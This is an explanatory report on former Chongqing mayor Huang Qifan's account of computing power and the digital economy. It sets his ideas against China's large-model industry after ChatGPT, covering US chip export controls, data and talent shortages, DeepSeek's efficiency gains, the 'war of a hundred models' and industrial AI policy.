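# Huang Qifan on ChatGPT, large models and China's generative AI industry

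## Huang Qifan and his earlier account of the digital economy

Huang Qifan (黄奇帆, born in 1952) is a Chinese politician who was mayor of Chongqing, a municipality of provincial rank in south-western China, from 2009 to 2016. He has since become a prominent commentator on the economy, including finance, property, industrial policy and technology. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and over the next two years Huang was one of the public figures in China who discussed the technology behind it, the large language model (大模型, "large model" for short). A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions, write and code. Huang had already developed a theory of the digital economy, and computing power (算力), the capacity to process data, was a major part of it.

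### From Shanghai to Chongqing

Huang's background is in industry and economic administration, not computer science. He started work in a Shanghai coking plant at sixteen and returned as a technician after studying at a mechanical college. He entered politics in 1983, according to *End of an era for mayor who survived Bo Xilai scandal*, a South China Morning Post profile from the time of his resignation in December 2016. His later posts in Shanghai were mostly economic. According to *Huang Qifan*, a short World Economic Forum biography, he held senior jobs in the development of Pudong, the city's new financial district, and headed the Shanghai Economic Commission.

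Huang moved to Chongqing as vice-mayor in 2001 and became acting mayor in 2009 and mayor in 2010, according to China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials. The South China Morning Post credited him with holding down house prices, opening cross-border rail links and building up an electronics industry to reduce the city's dependence on coal and steel. Chongqing's economy grew by 10.7 per cent in the first three quarters of 2016, the fastest rate in the country. His experience of bringing hardware manufacturing to a poor inland city is the best reason to take him seriously on AI as an industry, though it gives him no special authority on how the models work.

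After Chongqing, Huang was vice-chairman of the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's parliament. Saillofest's *Pourquoi Pékin purge l'ancien maire de Chongqing, Huang Qifan ?* (2026) dates this post to 2017 and 2018. Huang then took up advisory and academic roles. In October 2026 he was still an academic adviser to the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, and held a senior post on the academic committee at the China Institute for Innovation and Development Strategy, according to The Straits Times' *Former right-hand man of purged Chongqing chief Bo Xilai under probe* (2026).

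On 13 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the National Commission of Supervision announced that they were investigating Huang for "suspected severe violations of Party discipline and the law" (Xinhua, *Former Chongqing mayor Huang Qifan under probe*, 2026). The announcement gave no details of the alleged conduct.

### Five technologies in one body

Huang set out his framework in 《数字经济：内涵与路径》 ("The Digital Economy: Meaning and Paths"), a 2022 book he wrote with Zhu Yan and Shao Ping. The third chapter, titled *數字生產力* ("Digital Productive Forces") in the Hong Kong edition, is the part relevant to AI. Its figures run to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Because the book was written jointly, Huang put his name to its positions but may not have drafted any particular sentence.

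The three start from the Marxist concept of productive forces, which comprise the tools of labour, the things labour works on and the labourers. In farming, these were draught animals, land and farmers; in industry, they were machines, factories and workers. They argue that in the digital economy they are algorithms, connections and analysts. On this view, an algorithm is a means of production just as a lathe is, so a country short of good algorithms has an industrial capacity problem.

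Five technologies supply these forces: cloud computing, big data, artificial intelligence, blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can alter) and fifth-generation mobile networks. Huang and his co-authors explain how they fit together by comparing them to a human body:

- Networks, meaning the internet, the mobile internet and the internet of things, are the nervous system.
- Big data is the organs and the skin.
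- Cloud computing is the spine from which the organs hang.
- Artificial intelligence is the brain and nerve endings, and also the soul.
- Blockchain is the genes, because its records are traceable and hard to tamper with.

The comparison implies that the parts of the digital economy depend on one another. In it, a cloud without data is a hollow skeleton, and the organs and spine cannot work together without a network. Investment in one part therefore earns little until the others are in place.

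The book describes the cloud as hardware, meaning data centres full of servers that store data, calculate and communicate. It measures a cloud's size by the number of servers. By its count, Beijing had about 250,000 in 2015 and Google about 1.5 million worldwide. It calls data "big" because it includes a static stock (such as a digitised library), a constant flow from phones and payments, and the new data that calculation produces. Firms then sell the results in three layers: raw infrastructure, data platforms, and algorithms as software.

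Artificial intelligence makes the data useful. Filtering turns data into information, generalisation turns information into knowledge, and applying knowledge to a decision is what Huang and his co-authors call wisdom. *數字生產力* gives big data, algorithms and high-speed calculation as the three conditions for this, each useless without the others. An algorithm needs data to "feed" it through repeated training, and neither helps if the calculation takes too long.

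Their example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. Engineers gave it the records of human games and ran it tens or hundreds of thousands of times, and it improved with each run. The example is a sound illustration of learning by repetition, but it is weaker evidence for the need to collect human data. Later in 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used computing power to generate all its training data by playing against itself, and became stronger than the version that had studied human games.

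The economic payoff comes from what the book calls "five-complete" information (五全信息): data that covers every place, every step of a process and every setting, and that allows complete analysis and connects every chain of value. The book argues that an industry that can use such data will reorganise itself and displace its older form. A bus company, for example, could record passenger flows, sell services based on the data and use the income to cut fares. Huang and his co-authors give no estimate of what anyone would pay for the data, so this remains a conjecture. They also estimate that digital methods could add 4 to 5 trillion yuan of value a year to China's industrial output of about 90 trillion yuan, but this figure depends on their assumption that those methods raise efficiency by 5 per cent.

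### What counts as computing power

In ordinary usage among AI developers, computing power means the number and speed of the chips that can train and run models. *數字生產力* uses the word much more broadly, for five abilities:

| Ability | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Calculation speed | Chips, servers and supercomputers |
| Algorithms | The work of mathematicians and programmers who develop and improve them |
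| Data storage | Static data, changing data and the products of earlier calculation |
| Communications | The number of 5G base stations; speed, delay, bandwidth, reliability and energy use |
| Cloud services | The scale of data centres and the number of servers |

Right after this list, Huang claims that computing power will be the core of competition between countries, and between regions, in the digital age. People remember the passage for this claim.

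Under this broad definition, each of the 1.559 million 5G base stations China had built by the end of March 2022 adds to the country's computing power, although none of them helps to train a language model. A country can thus do very well on the broad measure and still lack the one component that a particular technology needs. A smaller difficulty is that the book treats algorithms and data as conditions separate from calculation when it explains artificial intelligence, but later lists algorithms and data storage as parts of computing power. Anyone who reads a statement by Huang that China is strong or weak in 算力 has to work out which sense he intends.

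The book also traces the speed of calculation from the abacus, at two or three operations a second, through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to supercomputers. It cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for the idea that machines will reach a turning point when they pass the speed of the human brain, which Huang's book puts at 10^17 operations a second. By the book's own account, Chinese supercomputers had reached that speed around 2015, but no turning point followed. Huang and his co-authors reply that a supercomputer is thousands of machines working together, whereas their threshold is for a single chip. This distinction has turned out to matter little for large models, provided the links between the chips are fast enough.

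Computing power is also the last of six fields in which the book describes China as weak. The others are high-performance chips, sensors and instruments, mobile communications, operating systems and industrial software. It reports that three companies held about 80 per cent of the world market for chip-design software, and that only ASML of the Netherlands could mass-produce the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which China could not buy. Huang and his co-authors thought the gap in sensors was even wider. That ranking makes sense for factories full of connected machines, which they mainly had in mind in 2022, but less so for chatbots, which hardly need sensors.

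No transcript of Huang's 2023 and 2024 remarks on ChatGPT and large models has surfaced with a confirmed occasion, date and publisher, so a chronology cannot yet be drawn up. Even such a transcript would need to be read with some caution, because Chinese outlets often print conference speeches from stenographers' notes that the speaker has not reviewed.

### ChatGPT, its chips and the export controls

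OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Chen Yongwei (陈永伟, 2023) recounts in *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT") that it passed a million users in five days and 100 million in under two months. Chen classes it as generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, as opposed to the older "analytical" kind. The AI in Huang's book is almost all analytical, sifting data so that someone can make a decision. Chen attributes the rise of generative AI to progress in the same three ingredients that Huang lists, algorithms, computing power and data, but considers the advance in algorithms the most important.

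Building such a model begins with training. Developers cut a huge body of text into short units called tokens and have the network predict each token from those before it. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training looks for the values that make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A confident wrong guess makes L large. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect L, adjusts each one slightly to reduce L, and repeats.

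The result is a model that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a GPT-3.5 series model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a Tsinghua University survey of the industry, Zhu Yashu and Liu Bibo (2024) credit this step with gains that adding parameters alone would not have brought. They also attribute OpenAI's success partly to very large sums of money and strong computing power.

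Large models are expensive to train because they need so much computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip when ChatGPT appeared, performs at most 312 trillion such operations a second. At that speed, one A100 would need about 32 years and a thousand would need 12 days. In practice, a thousand would take more like a month, because chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them.

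Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per word than training, about two operations per parameter for each token. But every answer requires more computation, so a popular service can eventually need more chips than training did.

Ordinary processors are poor at this work because they carry out varied instructions quickly but only a few at a time. A neural network needs enormous numbers of identical multiplications and additions at once, and AI chips devote most of their area to these. Memory and communication between chips matter almost as much. GPT-3's parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, and an A100 holds at most 80, so even running the model requires several chips that constantly exchange results.

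American export controls targeted these properties. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release, the US Department of Commerce began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of chips that met two thresholds. One was for processing performance and the other was for the speed of data transfer to other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both. The same rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not easily replace the imports with its own production. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the department dropped the transfer-speed test, which brought the A800 under the controls.

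The controls did not remove chips already in China, and their early versions did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. Washington has since revised the controls several times. Even with these gaps, they directly affected any attempt to copy OpenAI. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, estimated that a Chinese ChatGPT would need "tens of thousands of A100 chips", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's ChatGPT ambitions must overcome US trade restrictions on advanced AI chips*. A year after ChatGPT's release, Pan reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago* that the lack of access to advanced chips still limited Chinese developers' computing power.

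## How far behind the United States: computing power, data and talent

Without a transcript of Huang's remarks on ChatGPT, this report has no estimate from him of how far China lagged behind the United States in 2023 or 2024, and no ranking of the causes. The closest available source is a speech he gave in Beijing on 2 April 2024, at a forum run by a research institute under the industry ministry. There he compared the two countries on a different measure, the share of GDP from producer services (services firms need around production, such as research, testing, logistics, finance and patent work). Qi, Wu and Lu (2024), in *2024赛迪论坛 专题*, report that he put this share at 17 to 18 per cent in China, 50 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in the European Union.

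The Chinese figure follows from his other numbers, since he put all services at about 54 per cent of GDP and gave two-thirds of that to consumer services. The American figure is harder to check, because it depends on which activities count as producer services. Huang argued that Chinese manufacturing is large but not strong because of this gap, rather than any weakness in the factories. His example was Apple, which has no production lines but does the research and controls the services around its products. In the speech as Qi and colleagues report it, he did not mention ChatGPT or large models, so applying his argument to them is an inference. OpenAI would fit the argument quite well, though, because his list of producer services includes research and digital technology.

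Huang's 2022 book names data, algorithms and fast calculation as the three inputs. Algorithms depend on mathematicians and programmers, so talent is effectively an input too. Evidence of how short China was of each when ChatGPT appeared has to come from other people.

### Estimates of the lag in 2023

Chinese researchers and executives mostly admitted they were behind. The founder of the speech-technology company iFlytek said Chinese models were far behind the best, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*. He said developers still had to work out general-purpose pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which together make up most of the method used to build ChatGPT.

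Estimates of the gap varied considerably. In May, *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023) reported a lag of one to two generations. Qiu Xipeng, who led work on the MOSS model at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Liu that Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT as chatbots but could not keep up as productivity tools. The Economist put the lag at two to three years and attributed it to training data, chips and talent, according to a digest of its article by the news site BlockTempo. In November, the Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023) reported that industry insiders put the lag at a year to a year and a half.

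These estimates use different units, so they don't show that the gap narrowed steadily. A "generation" could mean the less than four months between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI also kept improving its products, so a company could match the ChatGPT of November 2022 and still be well behind what OpenAI was selling by the time it did. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University gave perhaps the most careful answer, telling Jin (2023), in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*, that ChatGPT had widened the gap and that six months of trying to catch up had narrowed it somewhat, without any qualitative change.

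### Computing power

Computing power determines how long a training run takes, and therefore which runs are worth attempting. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second for a whole day. If an A100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 0.312 petaflop/s, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, then:

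days of training = 3,640 ÷ (number of chips × 0.312 × 0.4)

| A100 chips | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | about 3 days |
| 30,000 | about 1 day |

The top row shows Fudan's position. Qian (2023), in *Lack of High-End GPUs Stymies Chinese ChatGPT-Like Bot Developers*, puts the number of A100s at 32 for MOSS and 30,000 for ChatGPT. The comparison is a little unfair, because training a model of GPT-3's size doesn't require 30,000 A100s. That number makes more sense for answering millions of users.

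Fudan got round the problem by starting with an existing model. According to the university's published description, the version of MOSS it released in April 2023 began as a 16-billion-parameter model that the American company Salesforce had already trained, and Fudan continued the training on about 120 billion more tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the additional training took some 133 petaflop/s-days, or about a month on 32 chips. A university group could therefore adapt a mid-sized foreign model, but building a model like GPT-3 would have taken it too long to be useful.

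Qian cites analysts who put the cost of training a model like GPT-3 at more than $4 million, which would rule out most small companies but not Baidu or Alibaba. Once the export controls were in force, however, even the large companies could not easily buy thousands of fast chips with fast links between them in one place. Chen Yunwen, founder of the data company DataGrand, complained that China's existing rental platforms offered too little computing power at too high a price. He added that before large models, almost nothing in China had required so much computing power.

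National totals hid this shortage. Jin (2023), in *China Has Large-Scale But Weak AI Computing Power, Experts Say*, quotes Xu Feng, of a state institute for scientific information, as saying that China had more very large data centres than the United States but less computing power. The same article puts China's AI computing power at 155.2 exaflops in 2021, but the power of all its data-centre servers, which should include AI computing, at over 140 exaflops at the end of that year. The two figures probably measure calculations at different levels of precision, as AI chips are much faster with short, rough numbers than with long, exact ones.

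Jin also reports that training ChatGPT would need at least seven data centres, each rated at 500 petaflop/s-days and costing 3 billion yuan. A petaflop/s-day is a unit of work, but the claim uses it as a unit of speed. If each centre can do 500 petaflop/s-days of work in a day, one would finish the training in just over a week, and seven would finish it in about a day. The claim therefore overstates the cost of entry sevenfold.

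China has since built a great deal of computing power, but apparently without narrowing the gap. In May 2024 Caixin Global (2024) reported that the United States had ten times China's AI computing power, in an article about an executive of SenseTime, an AI company with an interest in more investment. A year later RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also put the ratio at roughly ten to one. Either both countries had grown at the same pace or sources were repeating a convenient round number. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined the hardware and found that Chinese chips were catching up on several measures of calculation and data transfer, but that major bottlenecks remained.

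Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 illustrates both halves of that finding. It links 384 of Huawei's own Ascend chips through a high-speed network and delivers more than 300 petaflop/s, according to the news site Huanqiu. At the same 40 per cent, one such machine could train GPT-3 in a month without any American processor. But each Ascend chip contributes only about 0.8 petaflop/s, roughly a third of what Nvidia's leading chip offered in 2025, so Huawei has to compensate with more chips and with networking. Zheng Weimin told Huanqiu in early 2026 that Chinese hardware was improving markedly and that the weak point was now the software and tools that developers rely on. RAND likewise considers Nvidia's software and networking unmatched by Chinese alternatives.

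### Data

Before ChatGPT, many people believed that China's mass of personal data gave it an advantage. Fortune's *ChatGPT’s rise has China scrambling to catch up* (2023) describes this belief and how ChatGPT undermined it. Records of payments, journeys and faces help recommend products or recognise people, but a language model needs books, papers, computer code and well-written web pages. Huang's "five-complete" information, which covers bus passengers and supply chains, is the first kind of data.

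At the forum where Huang spoke in April 2024, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, still held the older view that China's population and internet gave it very rich data resources. He may well have been right about the total volume, but volume is a poor guide to how much data a developer can use. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering, a little over 1 per cent. Chinese makes up about 5 per cent of that archive, compared with about 45 per cent for English, partly because so much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat that outside crawlers cannot read.

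Liu Jie of the cloud company UCloud made the same distinction at a conference in Guiyang in May 2023, treating the shortage of data and its poor quality as separate problems. He added that high-end computing power was also short (Xie and Zhang, 2023). Improving the quality of the data is mostly a matter of labour. Zhang Zhihua, a machine learning specialist at Peking University, argued in April 2023 that China had plenty of data and plenty of people to clean and label it, and could therefore solve this problem by itself (*关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议*, "Analysis and Suggestions on the State of AI in China").

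Events have mostly proved Huang right, though besides cleaning their data, Chinese developers stopped depending on Chinese text. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many as GPT-3, and most of them were English or Chinese. A model can learn facts and reasoning in one language and use them in another, so a shortage of good Chinese prose matters less than people assumed in the 2023 debate. The shortage still matters for Chinese law, history and idiom, where there are few English sources.

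DeepSeek also reduced the need for human examples in training models to reason. In an experiment published in January 2025, it gave a model mathematics and programming problems with answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. The model improved without human-written solutions, much as AlphaGo Zero had improved without human games. Developers still lack data from factories and mines. Huanqiu describes the core records there as closed and scarce, and much of what developers want exists only as the intuition of experienced workers.

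### Talent

Zhang Zhihua thought the main problem was the scarcity of top people who had mastered both algorithms and engineering, not data or chips. He listed five ingredients of AI (algorithms, computing power, engineering, data and a market) and considered the market China's great advantage. He accepted that chips were a weakness China could not fix quickly.

He also argued that ChatGPT caught China unprepared because Chinese researchers had concentrated on computer vision, where a picture means the same in any country and the commercial market was clear. They were weaker in language processing and in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. ChatGPT combined these two fields, so China could have a very large number of AI engineers but few with the relevant experience.

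The engineering half of his complaint is less obvious to an outsider. Engineers have to decide how to divide a large model's training among the chips. They can give each chip different text (data parallelism), different pieces of the network (model parallelism) or different specialised sub-networks (expert parallelism), and a large run usually mixes these. A bad division leaves expensive chips idle while others finish. Zheng described this work at the Guiyang conference, using a model that his colleagues had trained on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. According to Xie and Zhang, he said that fitting the mix of data and expert parallelism to the machine's network made training up to 1.6 times as fast as other strategies. At best, that is equivalent to adding 60 per cent more chips, and a handful of people who understood both the model and the machine achieved it.

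Miao made a related point in 2024, describing OpenAI as a nine-year-old company of 700 people. The size of a national workforce hardly matters to a company that small. China was also training many researchers but losing many of the best. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied the researchers behind papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 and found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 per cent worked there. Among roughly the top 2 per cent of researchers, 12 per cent worked in China and 57 per cent in the United States.

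DeepSeek's hiring suggests that this talent shortage was easier to fix than it looked. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from overseas. This shows that an ambitious laboratory could find the people it needed in China within two years of ChatGPT, though not that the country as a whole had enough of them.

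### DeepSeek and the ranking of the shortages

Huang comes closest to ranking the three in his book, where his list of China's weak fields includes chips and computing power but not data or talent. Zhou Ming, founder of the Beijing start-up Langboat, took almost the opposite view in March 2023. He agreed that the whole industry was short of computing power, but thought the real task was to understand large models better and improve the algorithms until the models needed less of it. "We can make big models even with very small GPUs," he told Qian (GPUs are chips like the A100).

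DeepSeek's V3 is the best test of that claim because the company published enough detail to check the arithmetic. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. At about six operations per parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), roughly ten times as many as GPT-3. DeepSeek did this in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China with slower links between chips. Using every parameter for every token would have taken the same chips more than two and a half years. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation in 8-bit numbers, which are faster and take less memory, and wrote its own code to keep the slower links from holding up the calculation.

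Zhou was therefore right that better algorithms can replace a great many chips, but wrong if he meant that a few chips would be enough. DeepSeek's cluster had the raw speed of about 6,500 A100s, some 200 times what Fudan had. Its chips were American, and the rule change that barred sales of the A800 to China barred sales of these chips too. The company's widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million covers only the final run at an assumed rental price, and excludes staff, earlier research and failed experiments. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of the saving depended on American computing power.

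The argument that V3 proves the export controls do not matter is also weakened by DeepSeek's decision to publish its methods, because American laboratories can use them on far more chips. Liang told 36Kr that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Of the rival rankings, Zhang's was probably the best for 2023, when few teams in China knew how to run a large training job. By 2025 several did, and the remaining shortage was the one Zhang had considered hard to fix quickly.

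Chinese developers say the same. At a summit at Tsinghua in January 2026, speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at under 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One thought even that might be "highly optimistic". Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called computing power the biggest disadvantage and estimated that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much.

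Chinese models have come much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips have. *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF in August 2024, already described a closing gap in performance. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones, whereas most estimates in 2023 had put the gap at one to three years. In September 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that Chinese models had led the world for several weeks in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had the most parameters of any model free to download (*大模型练好“通用能力”学深“专业课”走进千行百业*). Neither fact measures ability, since developers often choose a model because it is cheap, and a larger model is not always better.

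RAND objects that rankings of models overlook what computing power is now used for. If an AI system can do the work of a remote employee, the number of these AI employees a country can run depends on its chips, however capable each employee is. Zheng told Huanqiu that demand in China had already shifted from training models to running them. Comparing public models also makes China look somewhat closer to the United States than it is, because the leading American laboratories have stronger systems that they have not released.

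## The number of Chinese models and the industrial strategy he proposes

Scarce chips go further when few developers share them, but in 2023 Chinese companies, universities and institutes released so many large models that the Chinese press called this the "war of a hundred models" (百模大战). Huang does not mention it in any text that can be traced to him, so it is unknown whether he saw waste, healthy competition or both.

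### What the counts include

The first widely quoted count came from a research institute under the science ministry in late May 2023. According to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023), the institute found at least 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters, including 38 from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong. The count included models for images and speech, although the institute's head said there were few of these. A billion parameters is also a low threshold, since GPT-3 had 175 billion.

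In early July Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报, 2023) put the number of releases at "dozens" and described the war of a hundred models as about to break out, so the name slightly overstated the number at the time. By November Pan counted more than 100 large language models on the market. That same month Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, put the number at 238 for October, according to the South China Morning Post. Li compared this with 79 in June, so he was probably continuing the institute's count, which included small models.

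Since August 2023, most companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the internet regulator, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Shanghai had 60 of them, according to Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2025), and the Shanghai science and technology commission (上海市科委) gave the city's total as 137 in its report on 2025. These figures count services cleared for public use, and one developer can register several.

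### Was it waste?

Li called the repeated launches "a huge waste of resources" and wanted the government to encourage applications instead. He had an interest in saying so, because Baidu already had a large model and would have gained from fewer rivals. But outsiders complained too. In *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, Lin Zhijia (2023) described the Chinese models as similar to one another and not yet good enough to sell.

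Simple arithmetic shows what the charge amounts to. Suppose China had 10,000 A100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and divided them evenly:

| Developers | Chips each | Time to train GPT-3 | Time for a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month |
| 3 | 3,333 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | 100 | 290 days | 8 years |

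If the chips were split evenly among a hundred developers, each would need 290 days to reproduce a model that was already three years old, and none could attempt V3. A single developer using all the chips to train one model after another would also produce a hundred models in 290 days, but it would have the first after three days and could learn from each run before starting the next.

China never divided its chips evenly, though, and most of the models in the counts were not on GPT-3's scale. A hundred A100s could train a one-billion-parameter model on as much text as GPT-3 used in less than two days. Many developers also started from a model that someone else had already trained. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power the rush used, and Li's complaint is more convincing about money and staff than about chips.

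There is also a decent case for having many developers, and DeepSeek is the best evidence for it. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 out of a hedge fund. An official choosing two or three national champions that spring would very likely have picked Baidu and Alibaba, and had no reason to consider a hedge fund. Nobody knew which approach would work, so the money spent on extra entrants partly went toward finding out.

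Price competition is easier to document. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at one yuan per million input tokens. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent, and Baidu had made two of its models free. By July, Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2024) reported, price wars and business models had become the main topics at Shanghai's annual AI conference, where a year earlier companies had competed on parameter counts and simple demonstrations. Low prices help the factories and offices that use the models, but leave developers less money for the next training run.

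Having a hundred projects plausibly helped develop talent, but this benefit is harder to measure. More people got the chance to run a large training job, though a team that only fine-tuned an existing model would have learned much less.

### How far the field has narrowed

By January 2025, Xinmin Weekly was describing a reshuffle that had left three camps: the internet giants, the new AI start-ups and the older AI companies. Two months later, the investor Kai-Fu Lee forecast that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the three Chinese developers to remain. His own start-up, 01.AI, had stopped training the largest models.

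Three now looks too low. In *人工智能+的关键* ("The Key to AI Plus"), Huang Zhuo (a Peking University economist, not Huang Qifan) and Zhou Ding (2026) name Kimi, GLM and Qwen alongside DeepSeek as leading Chinese open models. Kimi and GLM come from start-ups that Lee left off his list. But Lee was right about the direction. Few companies can still pay for a frontier training run, while registrations keep rising because adapting an existing model is cheap.

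Lee had also warned in 2023 that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would become "a ceiling" for Chinese companies, because foreign developers kept their best work private. That warning has held up poorly, because Chinese laboratories now publish some of the strongest open models. A small company can start from one of these without training its own or depending on an American supplier.

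### Huang's strategy, measure by measure

Huang's fullest account of an industrial strategy in these years is his March 2024 essay *围绕新制造、新服务、新业务，推动新质生产力发展*, which Peking University's National School of Development included in a collection. It discusses "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), a phrase Xi Jinping introduced in September 2023 for growth led by innovation. Huang divides these forces into new manufacturing, new services and new forms of business. Like his reported April 2024 speech, the essay does not mention ChatGPT or large models, so the same caution applies.

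Huang does not discuss who should build general-purpose models. His test for new manufacturing is that a technology must be disruptive and bring at least one new scientific discovery, manufacturing technique, production tool, factor of production or product. A large model would easily qualify as a new tool, but the test applies to technologies, so it can't be used to choose between a hundred companies that have the same one.

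City governments did, to some extent, choose which developers to back. In February 2023, Beijing promised to support "leading enterprises" in building models comparable to ChatGPT, according to ChinaTalk. In October, Shanghai's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023) set out a support scheme for large-model developers.

**Manufacturing and industry models.** Huang wants platforms that connect several hundred service companies (in design, finance and logistics, for example), several thousand manufacturers and more than ten thousand suppliers of materials. The platform would collect consumers' preferences from around the world and pass them down the chain, so that factories could make small batches of goods to order as cheaply as mass-produced ones. He expects the city that hosts such a platform to gain hundreds of billions or even trillions of yuan in sales, and a similar volume of financial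 settlement.

The bottleneck he means is the weakness of the services around Chinese factories. But a platform of this kind would also produce the industrial records that AI developers lack and need for industry models. Developers usually build such a model by training a general-purpose model further on material from one field. Tang Daosheng, the head of Tencent's cloud business, made the commercial case for industry models in July 2023, arguing that a general-purpose model can solve 70 to 80 per cent of the problems in a hundred settings without fully meeting one company's needs (Wenhui Bao).

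An Xiaopeng, a specialist in industrial digitisation, was wary of taking this too far. In an interview with China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2024), he compared two ways of checking drone photographs of power lines. An older specialised system reported only that a pin was "not standard". A large model found that three of ten bolts had faulty pins, described each fault and recommended a repair. He thought strong general-purpose models would beat the older specialised systems on cost and quality, and he wanted a single national market in which base models and industry models had distinct roles.

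National policy now backs both general-purpose and industry models. The State Council's AI Plus document of 2025 covers science, industry, public welfare and government, according to a Bank of China research report (2025). The industry ministry's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* cover sectors such as new materials, aerospace and semiconductors in detail. The five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for both types of model to develop together. CCTV gives the example of the steelmaker Baosteel, which trained a model on decades of its own furnace data. The model now adjusts the furnace as conditions inside it change, a job that used to depend on the foreman's experience.

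Baosteel, however, owned all the data it used. Huang's platform would need thousands of separate companies to share theirs, and he does not explain why suppliers would agree. A supplier that reveals its costs and spare capacity to its customers weakens its position in price negotiations.

Huang calls data a new factor of production, alongside labour, capital and energy, and argues that it changes how the others combine. On this point he was following official policy, which the Communist Party had adopted in 2019.

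Governments have since tried to increase the supply of training data directly. Beijing opened 15,880 public-sector datasets to AI companies in 2023, ChinaTalk reported. Kupasi, a company that prepares training data, launched in Shanghai in March 2024. It has promised 300 scarce datasets over three years for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, Xinmin Weekly reports.

Huang Zhuo and Zhou put the national stock of "high-quality" datasets at more than 1,565 petabytes in June 2026. At about four bytes per token, the text used to train DeepSeek's V3 would fill roughly 60 terabytes, so the national stock is about 26,000 times as large. Most of it must be images, video, sensor readings or other data that isn't prose. The total therefore doesn't measure how much text China has for language models, though the data may be very useful to industrial users such as steelworks.

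Huang's 2022 book stresses computing power, but his 2024 essay does not propose shared computing centres. The government had already started on them under the "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) programme, approved in full by February 2022. The programme puts data centres in western regions with cheap electricity to take on work from the east. This suits training better than services that must respond instantly, because training can tolerate a short delay in sending data. Chengdu–Chongqing is one of the programme's eight hubs, but Huang had left Chongqing's government five years earlier, and no evidence was found linking him to the choice.

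Huang Zhuo and Zhou report that the network now includes 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips each. If the chips are as fast as an A100, each cluster could train GPT-3 in about three days. The obstacle that stopped most Chinese developers in 2023 is therefore gone, at least for a model of that size, although the most advanced models have also improved since then.

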